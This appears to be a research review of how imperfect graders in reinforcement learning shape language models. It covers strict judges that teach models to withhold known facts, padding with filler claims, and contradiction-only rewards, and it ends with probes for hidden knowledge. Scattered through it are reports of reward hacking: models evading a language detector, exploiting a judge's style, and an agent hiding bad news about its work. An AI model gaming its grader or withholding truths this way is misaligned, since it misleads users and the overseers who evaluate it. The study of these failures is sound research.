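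*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) restates the theorem as a bound. A worse policy can score best only if the grader's errors favour it by at least as much as it loses in true value. Here the errors favour silence by 1.4 and silence loses only 1 in true value, so the best-scoring policy omits the true claim.

The parallel is limited because Lang and colleagues assume that what the person observes depends on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's actions. They set aside the case of an AI that tells people how things turned out, which is what an AI does when it gives a factual answer. The person in their model also weighs probabilities, whereas support-required grading gives an undecided claim the full penalty however likely it is to be true.

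Silence always earns 0 under the scoring rule, but a person reading a log draws conclusions from what is missing. A human grader who expects a detailed biography may mark down a thin one, which would discourage withholding. *RLHS* (2025) describes the work of Lang and colleagues as mainly about withholding information to avoid bad scores. In the CUDA example, though, the agent withholds bad news about its own work, which misleads the person about how well the agent did. A model that omits an obscure fact leaves the reader less informed but not necessarily misled.

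Developers could try to correct for the grader's limited view. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) traces both failures to training that ignores the difference between an outcome and what a person believes about it. When Lang and colleagues gave the training procedure the simulated person's exact beliefs, it found the best policy in three of four test cases where standard RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the feedback was compatible with more than one account of what the person valued. Real graders' beliefs are also much harder to specify than a simulated person's.

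### What the calculation leaves out

The scoring rule scores each claim separately, but training adjusts one network that answers all questions. The model receives only marks, not a or b, and each mark also affects its answers to other questions that it handles in a similar way. The model can therefore stop making a claim that the grader would have accepted because the grader rejected others like it, as Yue and Vance found with capitals that were not in the training questions.

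Training also stops short of the highest-reward policy, partly because of the KL penalty, which penalizes drift from the original model. If training maximizes the average reward minus β times that drift, it multiplies the starting odds of silence over assertion by e^(d/β), where d is the average reward for silence minus that for assertion. For the certain model with an expected score of −0.4, d is 0.4. With β = 0.2, the odds rise about 7.4 times, so a model that began by abstaining 1% of the time would end at about 7%. GRPO rescales rewards, so its figures would differ, but the penalty clearly matters. When Yue and Vance removed it, between 22% and 94% of their models' answers to new questions changed.

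The rule also assumes that a model responds to the stakes, but it may not if they are only described in its prompt. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), raising a scoring threshold stated in the prompt barely changed how often open models abstained. Training on the scores influences a model more than a sentence in a prompt does, but it can reinforce only what the model already produces. Goldberg points out that a grader can't reward "I don't know" if the model never says it, and suggests teaching the phrase by example first.

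The same limit makes silence hard to undo. Rad and colleagues show that an answer with zero probability stays at zero however good the grader is. If training teaches a model to abstain on every attempt at a question, a better grader introduced later would have no true answer to reward.

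## Do models trained on short answers withhold what they know?

The scoring rule predicts that a model will stop answering questions about a subject if its grader rejects most true answers about that subject. Yue and Vance tested this in 814 training runs with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In a typical run, the model answered 750 trivia questions from memory. It saw each question about five times and made eight attempts each time, and "I don't know" earned half a mark. The researchers then asked the model 750 other questions from the same collection, which were not used in training, and counted how often it said "I don't know" to questions it had answered correctly before training.

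Some runs used an answer key as the grader, and others used an LLM judge. Five of the judges were open models about the same size as the trained models, and they had no correct answer to compare with. Training with the main judge at its default threshold had led the models to answer almost everything, so Yue and Vance raised each judge's threshold. Their strict setting accepts only 35% of the untrained model's answers. A milder setting, called the matched setting here, accepts as many answers as the answer key does.

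### Capitals of states that no longer exist

In the training data from PopQA, Yue and Vance noticed that the judges often rejected correct answers about former states. They wrote a separate test on the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, and used none of it in training. Before training, Llama could name 187 of the former-state capitals and all 65 present-day ones. After training with one strict judge, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187 former-state capitals and 1% of the present-day ones. With that phrase blocked, it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had declined to give.

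Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of such a state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers.

Three other strict judges had similar effects. Across all four judges, Llama refused to name between 89% and 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Qwen between 53% and 82%. Neither model refused to name more than 6% of the present-day capitals.

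The judges could answer more of the questions than these figures suggest. When Yue and Vance put another set of trivia questions to the Qwen judge itself, it correctly answered 67% to 81% of the questions on which it had rejected a right answer. Most of its rejections came from the high threshold, which excludes many answers the judge rates as probably correct. The experiment is therefore mainly about claims that a grader cannot confirm to the required standard, and less about claims on which it has no information.

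The trained models also distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than their judges did. The strict OLMo-2 judge would have rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The Llama models trained with this judge refused 89% and 5%, respectively.

### Changing twelve verdicts

Those results do not show that rejecting the capitals caused the refusals, because a strict judge rejects many other answers too. To isolate the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge in training with a grader that replayed the judge's recorded rejections. They then set the verdicts on the twelve former-state answers by hand and left the rest unchanged.

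At the matched setting, Llama refused to give 5% of the former-state capitals it knew when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when the grader rejected all twelve. Each figure is an average of three runs, with a highest refusal rate of 13% in the first group and a lowest of 79% in the second.

The researchers repeated the test at the strict setting with a copy of another judge's rejections and varied how many of the twelve answers the grader rejected.

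| Former-state answers rejected in training | Known former-state capitals Llama refuses | Known former-state capitals Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four rejected answers were enough to make Llama withhold most of the answers in the category. The 31% in the first row is the average of two very different runs, at 9% and 54%. It shows that a strict grader can make a model withhold some of these capitals without rejecting any of the twelve.

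A control with random rejections tests how much strict grading makes models withhold when the rejections follow no pattern. The grader followed the answer key but rejected correct answers at random, often enough that the models abstained as much overall as those trained by strict judges. Llama then refused to give 50% of the former-state capitals, roughly half as many as it refused after training with the strict judges. Qwen refused 19%.

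The contrast is clearer at the matched setting, where Llama lost only 4–5% of the former-state capitals with random rejections, compared with 42% with the Qwen3.5 judge and 38% with the Mistral-Nemo judge. The figures for these two judges are averages of runs that ranged from 10% to 68%. With the other two judges, Llama lost only 3% and 7%. A model trained with a moderately strict judge might therefore lose most of a category or almost none of it.

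What models refuse also depends on which other questions the grader rejects. One artificial grader rejected whole kinds of question but no capitals. Models trained with it abstained on at least about two thirds of new questions, but refused at most 2% of the former-state capitals. Another grader rejected as many answers as a strict judge, but on randomly chosen questions. Llama trained with that grader refused 95% of the former-state capitals and 60% of the present-day ones. A sharp boundary appeared only when the grader rejected one kind of question and accepted similar ones.

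Yue and Vance found a second lost category: questions of the form "In what country is X?". They chose it because Llama models trained by the judges had refused about half of the five available examples, then tested it on new questions. Llama models trained by strict judges refused 83% of the country questions that the untrained model had answered correctly almost every time, compared with 42% after equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. At the matched setting, the judges did no more damage to this category than random rejections did.

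### Why the usual scores missed the loss

A strict judge mostly changes which questions a model refuses, and accuracy and abstention rates can miss this because they average over all questions. At the same overall abstention rate, models trained by strict judges withheld answers they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections.

In the twelve-verdict test at the matched setting, the models that lost the category abstained on 6% of new questions, and the models that kept it abstained on 8%. The ordinary test set of 750 questions contained only 11 former-state capitals that Llama knew. Refusing all 11 loses half a mark each, or 0.7 points in total on a scale of 100. The measured reward fell from 74.1 to 71.4, which a developer could easily mistake for normal variation between runs. Counting refusals separately for each kind of question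 would have revealed the loss.

Yue and Vance trained models on the majority vote of a jury of five judges, a common way to cancel out the faults of individual judges. The jury still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the models refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the questions about former-state capitals. Although the judges came from different companies, they often rejected the same right answers. When one of the four main judges rejected a right answer on PopQA, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases.

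This is weaker evidence against juries than it may seem, because the researchers made the jury as strict as a single strict judge. The jury was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it did not need to be that strict. If it had been set to accept as many wrong answers as moderately strict single judges do, it would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, while those judges rejected four to eight. Yue and Vance did not train a model with this more lenient jury.

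Graders that knew the answers did not cause the problem. Models trained with the answer key refused at most 2% of the former-state capitals, and models trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, as the grader refused none. Even a grader made from the untrained model's own most frequent answers preserved about nine in ten of the capitals.

### Wrong rewards in mathematics and code

Research on mathematics and programming is more reassuring about grading errors, although false rejections are common there too. Developers in these fields usually grade with a program that compares the final answer with a key or runs the code against tests. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a widely used mathematics checker had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were right. The researchers reviewed 200 of those by hand and disagreed with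 only one. The checker most often failed on answers containing ordinary words, unusual formatting or a different notation, such as an inequality where the key had an interval.

In training, these rejections mainly wasted attempts, because the model learns nothing from a question when every attempt is marked wrong. Early on, the checker found no correct attempt for about half of the questions, while a language model's check found none for 35%.

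Xu and colleagues then trained a small model, TinyV, to recheck the answers that the program rejected. Using TinyV raised the average score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Most of the gain came from a benchmark that the researchers had built from hard-to-verify answers. The false rejections had slowed learning, but they did not give the models an incentive to abstain, because abstaining earned no reward.

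Other experiments add grading errors on purpose. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short programs and sometimes reversed the test results for every attempt at a problem. When they did this 20% of the time, Qwen3 8B scored within one point of its result with correct rewards. At 30%, it lost about two points, though the uncertainty is wide enough that the loss could be larger.

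The arithmetic explains why training survives so many wrong rewards. Reversing all the results in a group changes the sign of every advantage A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A,

which points in the right direction as long as p is below one half. Errors on individual attempts did more damage. At a rate of only 10%, they lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. In both versions the researchers drew new errors each time a problem came up, and they state that their experiments do not model "persistent verifier blind spots".

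Real judges' errors are less random. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, September 2026) reports on training models with a range of judges that marked medical, legal and financial answers against lists of criteria. Training with one inexpensive judge, Gemma 4 26B, produced on average 95% of the improvement from the best judge in each comparison. Judges that agreed more with frontier models did not reliably produce better models. But after training with the weakest judge, the smallest model did much worse than before training.

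That study reports average scores, the kind of measure that missed the lost category, so it does not contradict the one on capitals. Frontier models also graded the final answers, so a doubt they shared with the training judge would not lower the score.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), a theoretical paper from the same month, assumes that the grader accepts every correct answer, which rules out false rejections, and studies what happens when it also accepts wrong ones. The paper proves that these errors cannot be detected from the training record, because the rewards would be identical if every accepted answer were right. In one of its experiments, the grader read only the last two digits of an output. It accepted 99.4% of the trained model's outputs, although only 2.2% of all its outputs were correct.

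The argument about the training record applies equally to rejections, since a rejected answer earns the same reward whether it is true or false. In an appendix, Moya and colleagues give the equation for a grader that makes both kinds of error:

P(correct) = P(accepted) − P(accepted but wrong) + P(correct but rejected).

Training favours accepted outputs, so it can shrink the last term. Total correctness may fall even as acceptance rises and accepted errors become rarer. The lost answers about the capitals of former states were part of this term.

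### Scattered and patterned rejections

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of grading errors matters more than their rate. They treat false rejections as the milder error because these remove useful feedback without rewarding bad answers. Their survey covers work up to September 2026, before Yue and Vance's study, and mostly concerns tasks where the model must attempt an answer.

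Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) provide the best support for the milder view in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models on sums with decimals. One grader rejected every correct answer that contained a common formatting mark. Another rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Both graders delayed learning but did not prevent it. Under the second grader, a Qwen model switched to Chinese, and an OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

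If a grader rejects English, a model can state the same sum in Chinese, but if it rejects true answers about Yugoslavia, rewording "Belgrade" is unlikely to help because the model can't change the subject of the question. Egashira and colleagues point out that a grader that rejects everything in one domain gives the model no useful signal there, so its performance can at best level off. Their models received no credit for staying silent, whereas Yue and Vance's received half a mark, which made silence the best option left.

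This doesn't explain why a dozen verdicts affected 187 other capitals. Yue and Vance compared two graders that wrongly rejected correct answers in different patterns. The first rejected 80% of the correct answers to eight kinds of question and 20% of the rest. The extra refusals were 87% as strong on new questions of those eight kinds as on the training questions. The second grader rejected correct answers to a random half of the questions of every kind, and almost none of the extra refusals carried over to new questions.

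The model can recognize a new question about a former state, but it cannot identify which new questions would have fallen in a randomly chosen half. Scattered errors can therefore affect only its answers to the questions where they occur, or its general willingness to answer.

False acceptances followed the same pattern. A judge accepted its own student's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones. The models had memorized particular wrong answers that earned a reward, and these didn't help on new questions.

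Correct verdicts on single answers did not carry over to new questions either. Yue and Vance compared the trained models with untrained ones, which answered each question 32 times and abstained where their answers disagreed most. At equal rates of abstention, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than the untrained models, and those trained with Sonnet as the grader scored 0.3 points higher. Training with a knowledgeable grader corrected only about one answer in a hundred on new questions. A model therefore learns much more from a grader's errors about a whole subject than from the grader's knowledge of individual facts.

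### When scattered rejections silence everything

Random false rejections can still do serious harm if abstaining earns a reward. In 17 of the 91 runs with random rejections, the model ended up refusing almost every question.

An ordinary answer key had the same effect on NQ-open, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. The key accepts an answer only if it matches one of a few short reference strings. It rejected 37–39% of the answers that an audit by Sonnet judged right, compared with 4–13% on the other two collections. The rejections were spread across all kinds of questions. If the key accepts 62% of true answers and no false ones, the break-even belief is 0.5/0.62, or about 81%. On many of these questions, the untrained models were much less sure than that.

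Llama models trained with this key abstained on 70% of new questions and scored 59.8, below the untrained model's 61.1. In four of the six Qwen runs, the model ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. Models trained by Sonnet on the same collection improved, to 65.2 for Llama and 60.5 for Qwen, which suggests the key was the problem. Sonnet also supplied the audit behind these scores, so the models it trained may have had some advantage.

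Training did more to the four silent Qwen models than make them decline to answer. When Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know", these models answered 4% of new questions correctly, compared with 26% for the untrained model. Almost half of the forced attempts produced no answer, so it is hard to tell whether training had erased the facts or damaged the models' ability to state them. Either way, blocking the phrase did not recover the facts, although it had recovered the capitals.

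### How far the results reach

Yue and Vance made their judges strict on purpose. At the default threshold, the models lost at most 1% of the former-state capitals in seven of the eight pairings of judge and model, and 12% in the eighth. But with most of these lenient judges, the models abstained much less often than models trained with the answer key. Yue and Vance also tried keeping the judges lenient and raising the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85. The models lost no category, but with the Qwen judge, the Qwen model abstained half as often as one trained with the answer key and gave twice as many wrong answers.

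The experiments also used easy facts. The training questions were about the best-known subjects in PopQA, and anyone with an encyclopedia could confirm that Vienna was the capital of Austria-Hungary. Using such facts let the researchers establish what each model knew, but the results provide little evidence about obscure or new claims. A model would probably be less sure of those to begin with, and so more likely to withhold them.

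Nobody has repeated the study on a model near the frontier. Three smaller models showed the same effect more weakly in another 446 runs. Larger models might therefore pick up a grader's doubts more easily, but the range of sizes is too narrow for this trend to be more than weak evidence. The strong judge that caused no loss was also far more capable than the models it trained, and developers of the most capable models have no such judge. The work on noisy rewards is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

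Both lost categories come from PopQA and involve answers of a few words. As a first step towards open-ended writing, Yue and Vance had two untrained models respond to 1,200 harmless requests and 500 harmful ones from ten categories. The judges' rejections of harmless responses did not concentrate in any category, so the researchers could not use the task to test for a lost category, and they did not train a model on it.

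## What happens to long answers when unsupported claims cost points?

A model can only answer a trivia question or decline, but when writing a biography it can also drop one claim and keep the rest, or replace a risky claim with a safer one. Penalizing unsupported claims can therefore change what a long answer contains without the model declining to answer.

The reward that Chen and colleagues at Meta designed for long answers is

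R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W,

where F and T are again the numbers of supported claims and of all claims. W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms stand for accuracy, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weight of the last two.

Because the accuracy term is an average, the break-even rule differs from the one for single claims. Suppose the grader would accept one further claim with probability q. Adding that claim raises the expected accuracy term only if

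q > F/(T + 1),

which means that the claim must be more likely to pass than the answer's current score. An answer with nine claims, all supported, scores 0.9. A tenth claim then lowers the expected score unless the grader is more than 90% likely to accept it, which is the threshold that a penalty of L = 9 would set. In an answer that scores 0.5, the same claim would face a threshold of only 50%. If the grader confirms 70% of true claims of some kind, a model that is certain of such a claim should still leave it out of any answer scoring above 0.7.

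Vague claims pass this test more easily than precise ones. A grader has one thing to confirm in "She was born in the nineteenth century" but several in a full birth date and village. The test also favors short answers, because a model can state its safest claims and stop. The 1 in the denominator discourages very short answers, since a single supported claim scores only 0.5. The detail term also favors longer answers slightly. In the example above, it lowers the threshold for the tenth claim from 90% to about 81% when λ = 0.1, and to 89% when λ = 0.01.

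### What the extra terms changed

Chen and colleagues at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of this reward and scored the results with VeriScore on six sets of prompts. A judge also compared each model's answers with those of the untrained model.

| Terms in the reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate against the untrained model |
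|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

According to the paper, training for accuracy alone makes answers much shorter and less detailed, but in this table the number of supported claims rose with the accuracy term alone. Relevance fell, and rewarding detail lowered it further because the model added true but general statements that had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50%, and the paper's main model uses accuracy and relevance with the detail weight set to zero.

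Answers did lose detail at an earlier stage, before reinforcement learning. The team had the model write ten answers to each prompt and fine-tuned it on the one with the highest share of supported claims. This raised accuracy by 10.9 points and cut the supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. Another method trains on pairs of better and worse answers. For this, the team accepted only pairs of similar length, because more accurate answers tend to be shorter and the model would otherwise have learned to be brief.

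Nobody has independently confirmed the improvements. Amatya and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the original training. The share of supported claims in biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original, and the number of supported claims fell slightly. They treat this as a result about the reduced training, not the method.

### Filler claims

Adding a truism raises the score of any answer because the grader is sure to accept it, so the inequality that excludes obscure truths still allows truisms. Amatya and colleagues use the term "filler claims" for supported claims that do not address the prompt, such as the remarks about garden designers in the Diego Suarez biography.

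Their other examples also come from a first run that rewarded accuracy alone. Asked about the artist Kubota Beisen, the model said it did not know him and described Japanese art of the Edo and Meiji periods, which earned 0.74. When asked for a biography of Alexandre Hohagen, it explained where his names come from and earned 0.75. For a question about Rangi Te Kanawa, it wrote about the better-known Kiri Te Kanawa, a soprano, and earned 0.67. Including the relevance term would not have changed much, since it adds at most 0.1 while the accuracy term can approach 1.

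Filler also inflates published scores. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the share of claims that were supported by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general factual requests. These figures are upper bounds on the inflation, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals.

### A reward for answers that nothing contradicts

Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington ran the closest available test of the two grading conventions. Their reward, Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward), is the contradiction-only rule from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. It fails the whole answer if the verifier finds a contradiction and passes it otherwise. The verifier is a language model that is instructed not to treat omissions as errors. It compares the answer with eight passages drawn from up to ten web pages, which the team collected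 in advance for each prompt, so a claim about anything outside those pages would normally pass.

Training with this reward cut the average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of supported claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to everyday requests, the model's score went from 54.7 to 53.9. A model trained with a VeriScore reward fell to 42.2.

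Many unsupported claims disappeared even though the reward did not penalize them, probably because an answer gets no reward if the passages contradict even one claim. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being contradicted, an answer with 30 claims passes 21% of the time and one with 14 claims passes 49% of the time. If a model cannot predict which of its doubtful claims the passages will contradict, it does best to drop most of them.

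Binary RAR does not reward a model for including true claims. An answer that makes no claims earns a reward of 1, the same as a perfect biography, so only the KL penalty discourages the model from dropping detail. When the team set the penalty's weight to 0.001 in a follow-up test, the model earned its rewards by giving brief, uninformative answers. A weight of 0.003 prevented this.

### Whether the treatment of undecided claims mattered

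The gap between 53.9 and 42.2 is weaker evidence for contradiction-only grading than it looks, because the two rewards differ in more than their treatment of undecided claims. Binary RAR judges the whole answer at once, while the VeriScore reward averages over separate claims and checks each against shorter passages. The team also stopped the VeriScore training after 1,000 steps, rather than the typical 2,000, to limit the damage to other abilities. They describe their VeriScore reward as the percentage of supported claims and don't mention the relevance term that the Meta team had found necessary.

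One of the team's follow-up tests changed VeriScore's claim-by-claim average only by counting undecided claims as correct, so the reward was the share of claims that nothing contradicted. The AlpacaEval score still fell because the model produced true statements that were less relevant to the request.

Padding raises the score under either convention as long as the reward is an average. If the evidence contradicts one claim in a ten-claim answer, the answer scores 0.9, and adding ten harmless claims raises that to 0.95. Under Binary RAR, the contradicted claim makes the score 0 regardless of the other claims. Averaging therefore seems to explain the padding better than the penalty for undecided claims.

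The model still exploited the grader's sensitivity to style when the team used only a binary mark, giving 1 to any answer with a VeriScore of at least 0.5. Having the verifier rate the whole answer from 0 to 10 failed in a similar way.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards again on five models, this time keeping the detail and relevance terms in the VeriScore reward. The two rewards' average scores never differed by more than 0.7 points. This suggests much of the earlier gap came from leaving those terms out. However, the score used in this comparison combines the share and number of supported claims and does not measure relevance.

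### When the model has to guess

Chen and colleagues at Washington also checked whether Binary RAR had made the model decline questions it could answer. On PopQA, the trained model said "I don't know" to 55.2% of questions, and the published rates imply that it answered 18.0% correctly. When told to give a best guess, it answered 20.6% correctly, about the same as the untrained model's 20.2%.

So the model had kept its knowledge, and abstaining lowered its score by about 2.6 points. If its other answers stayed the same, it would have been right on only about one in twenty of the questions it declined. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, forcing an answer added 4.6 points. Guessing randomly among the four options on the questions it had declined would have added nearly 7 points.

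This is very different from the capitals of former states, where Llama could name 94% of the capitals it had been declining to give. A strict judge rejects many right answers, but a short answer that sources contradict is usually wrong, so Binary RAR gave the model much less reason to abstain when it knew the answer. But PopQA averages also hid the loss of the capitals, and the Washington team did not report refusals by question type.

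### Training on trimmed answers

Developers can also shorten answers without using a reward, by changing the examples they train on. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, illustrate this with two sample answers about Bridget Driscoll, the first pedestrian recorded as killed by a car in Great Britain. One includes details the model may never have encountered, such as where she was born and where she lived. The other mentions only that she died in a motor accident. A model trained on answers of the first kind writes a long, error-ridden biography of Edith Wilson, while one trained on the second kind writes only that she was a former first lady.

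That pair is an illustration, and the controlled experiments behind it used short answers. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned one model to say "I don't know" on unfamiliar trivia questions, and another to say it equally often on randomly chosen ones. Only the first learned to abstain more as questions became less familiar. This contrast resembles the one between patterned and random rejections in Yue and Vance's experiments.

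The same paper reports that when every unfamiliar example in a reward model's training data was a false answer, the model gave low scores to unfamiliar answers in general, whether they were right or wrong. Kang and colleagues used this tendency to build "conservative" reward models that avoid overrating answers they cannot assess. They report that training with these models produced more factual biographies and plot summaries than training with standard reward models. This approach applies the logic of support-required grading to a grader that has no documents.

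To trim training answers well, a developer needs to know which details the model is unsure of. Luo and colleagues used web search as a proxy for that uncertainty. They had a reasoning model think through a question and answer it, then labelled each reasoning step reliable or unreliable based on the share of its claims that VeriScore could support. GPT-5 rewrote the answer to remove or soften anything based on unreliable steps, and they trained the model to produce both the labels and the revised answer.

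The final answers of the three Qwen models became 56–63% shorter, while their reasoning shrank by only 3–13%. For Qwen3-8B, the first stage of this training raised the share of claims that were supported from 60.2% to 70.8%. It also lowered recall, which measures the number of supported claims against a typical answer, from 79.4% to 73.1%. Recall rose for the Llama models, so this training does not always lower it.

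This method comes close to training a model to withhold knowledge in the sense used here, though its aim is to remove errors. The model may write a claim in its reasoning and then leave it out of the answer because similar claims lacked search support during training. When the researchers relabelled some steps from unreliable to reliable, the answers grew longer, so the labels control which claims reach the answer. The researchers did not check how many of the restored claims were true.

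### A fixed price for each claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, avoid the moving threshold by adding up claim scores instead of averaging them. Their model first lists its claims with a confidence for each, and the reward for the list is the sum of (z − ε), where z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one. With ε = 0.6, the setting in the main experiments, a claim raises the expected reward if it has more than a 60% chance of passing, however good the rest of the answer is. This is equivalent to a penalty of L = 1.5. At ε = 1, even a correct claim earns nothing, and the models became conservative and lost recall.

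This rule would still reward filler, since each truism earns 0.4. Liu and Wang therefore give −1 to any list that fails a relevance check. The training examples in the earlier stages also treat undecided claims separately, with a confidence of about 0.5 for them, above 0.8 for supported claims and near 0 for unsupported ones. The final reward goes back to two marks, with no separate one for undecided claims.

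On biographies, 65.9% of the model's claims had support, compared with 47.1% for the Meta method. The comparison is approximate, because Liu and Wang took the second figure from published results and let their own model split its own answers into claims. Their design also keeps doubtful claims, which may be true, in the list with their confidence attached, so a developer who wants fuller answers can lower the cut-off without retraining the model.

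### True claims that the scores leave out

All of these studies measure long answers mainly by counting supported claims, so a true claim that the evaluator cannot confirm never counts as knowledge. If training removes it, the evaluation records one fewer hallucination. For example, the number of supported claims stayed steady under Binary RAR, which Chen and colleagues at Washington interpret as the model filtering out uncertain statements while keeping its correct ones. But about 16 other claims per biography disappeared, and the evaluation had only ten 100-word passages in which to look for support.

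The evidence check by Amatya and colleagues gives a rough idea of what such a count can miss. Their untrained model made 27.6 claims per biography. The subject's Wikipedia article supported 5.5 of them and a web search supported 12.0, so at least 29% of the claims that failed against the article had support elsewhere. If the same share of the 16 missing claims were true, Binary RAR would have removed nearly five true claims per biography while the evaluation showed almost no loss. The real number is probably lower, since the model presumably dropped the claims it was least sure of. The estimate is also rough because the two studies used different models and sources.

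Other measures help only a little. A judge comparing two whole answers may notice that one is thin, but is unlikely to notice the absence of an obscure fact it has never encountered. Liu and Wang come closer with a benchmark that lists in advance the claims a good answer should contain, and their model's recall on it stayed competitive with the untrained model's. But the benchmark gives no credit for true claims that are not on the list. To measure the loss of true claims directly, researchers would need a set of facts that they can verify and the training grader cannot, and would have to count how often the model includes them unprompted before and after training.

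## Is the withheld knowledge still in the model?

When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama named most of the capitals it had declined to give, so training had not erased those facts. This test works for short answers, where a single phrase replaces the fact. A biography that leaves out a prize contains no such phrase to block, and the model may never have learned about the prize. Before calling the omission withholding, a researcher needs evidence of latent knowledge, which is information the model holds internally whether or not its outputs reveal it.

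### Ranking the right answer above the wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in a way that researchers can measure. They collect many possible answers to a question, give each a score, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge of the answer is then

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

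K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing an answer or of responding "True" when asked whether it is correct. Internal scores can also use hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes before producing each word. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

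Their internal score comes from a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state h and estimates whether the answer is correct:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

The term w·h is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. The researchers set the weights w and the constant b using answers they had already labelled. They chose questions that the model answered correctly and paired each right answer with a wrong one from the same model. The probe learns a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and the researchers can apply it to new questions.

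They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model produced 1,000 answers per question, and the researchers added the right answer if it was missing. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
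|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

K averaged 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score across the models and question types. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning could hardly reward those answers, because the model rarely or never gives them.

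This experiment did not penalize claims that a grader could not check, and the gap appeared anyway. Finding a gap in a model trained with a strict grader would therefore not show that the grader caused it. Researchers would have to measure the gap before and after the training.

K can also be perfect when there is considerable doubt about the answer. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first but gave it a probability of only 0.465. If that were the model's own confidence, it would do better to stay silent at L = 1, even with a perfect grader.

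### What a probe may be detecting

Some knowledge that looks hidden is visible in the output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small Qwen model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "YES" every time. An internal probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. Ranking by the difference between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO" did so 89% of the time, even though "YES" always scored higher. Moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a larger Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, the probe ranked conclusions only 0.8 percentage points better than the output scores did.

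A misplaced threshold cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because shifting all the scores by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. But Villuri and colleagues found another problem: when they had models write their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

A probe may also mostly detect how hard a question is. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes that read a different model's hidden states usually did about as well, since models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions where the two models differed, a model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics.

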